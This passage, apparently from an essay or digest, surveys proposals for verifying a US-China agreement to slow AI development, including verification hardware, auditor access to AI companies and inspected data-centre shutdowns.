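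People also disagree about whether a slowdown has to wait for new technology. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification tools would let the two countries pace AI development without naively trusting each other. Amodo develops verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. AI Frontiers argues that the countries could instead give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This would avoid waiting for new devices, but each country would have to let outsiders see some of its most valuable secrets.

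Without such access, an agreement to stop training would be much more disruptive. David (in Somerville) thinks a treaty signed today would probably require shutting down data centres, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off (*Recent work on AI workload verification*, 2026). Better verification tools would allow the data centres to reopen for inference.
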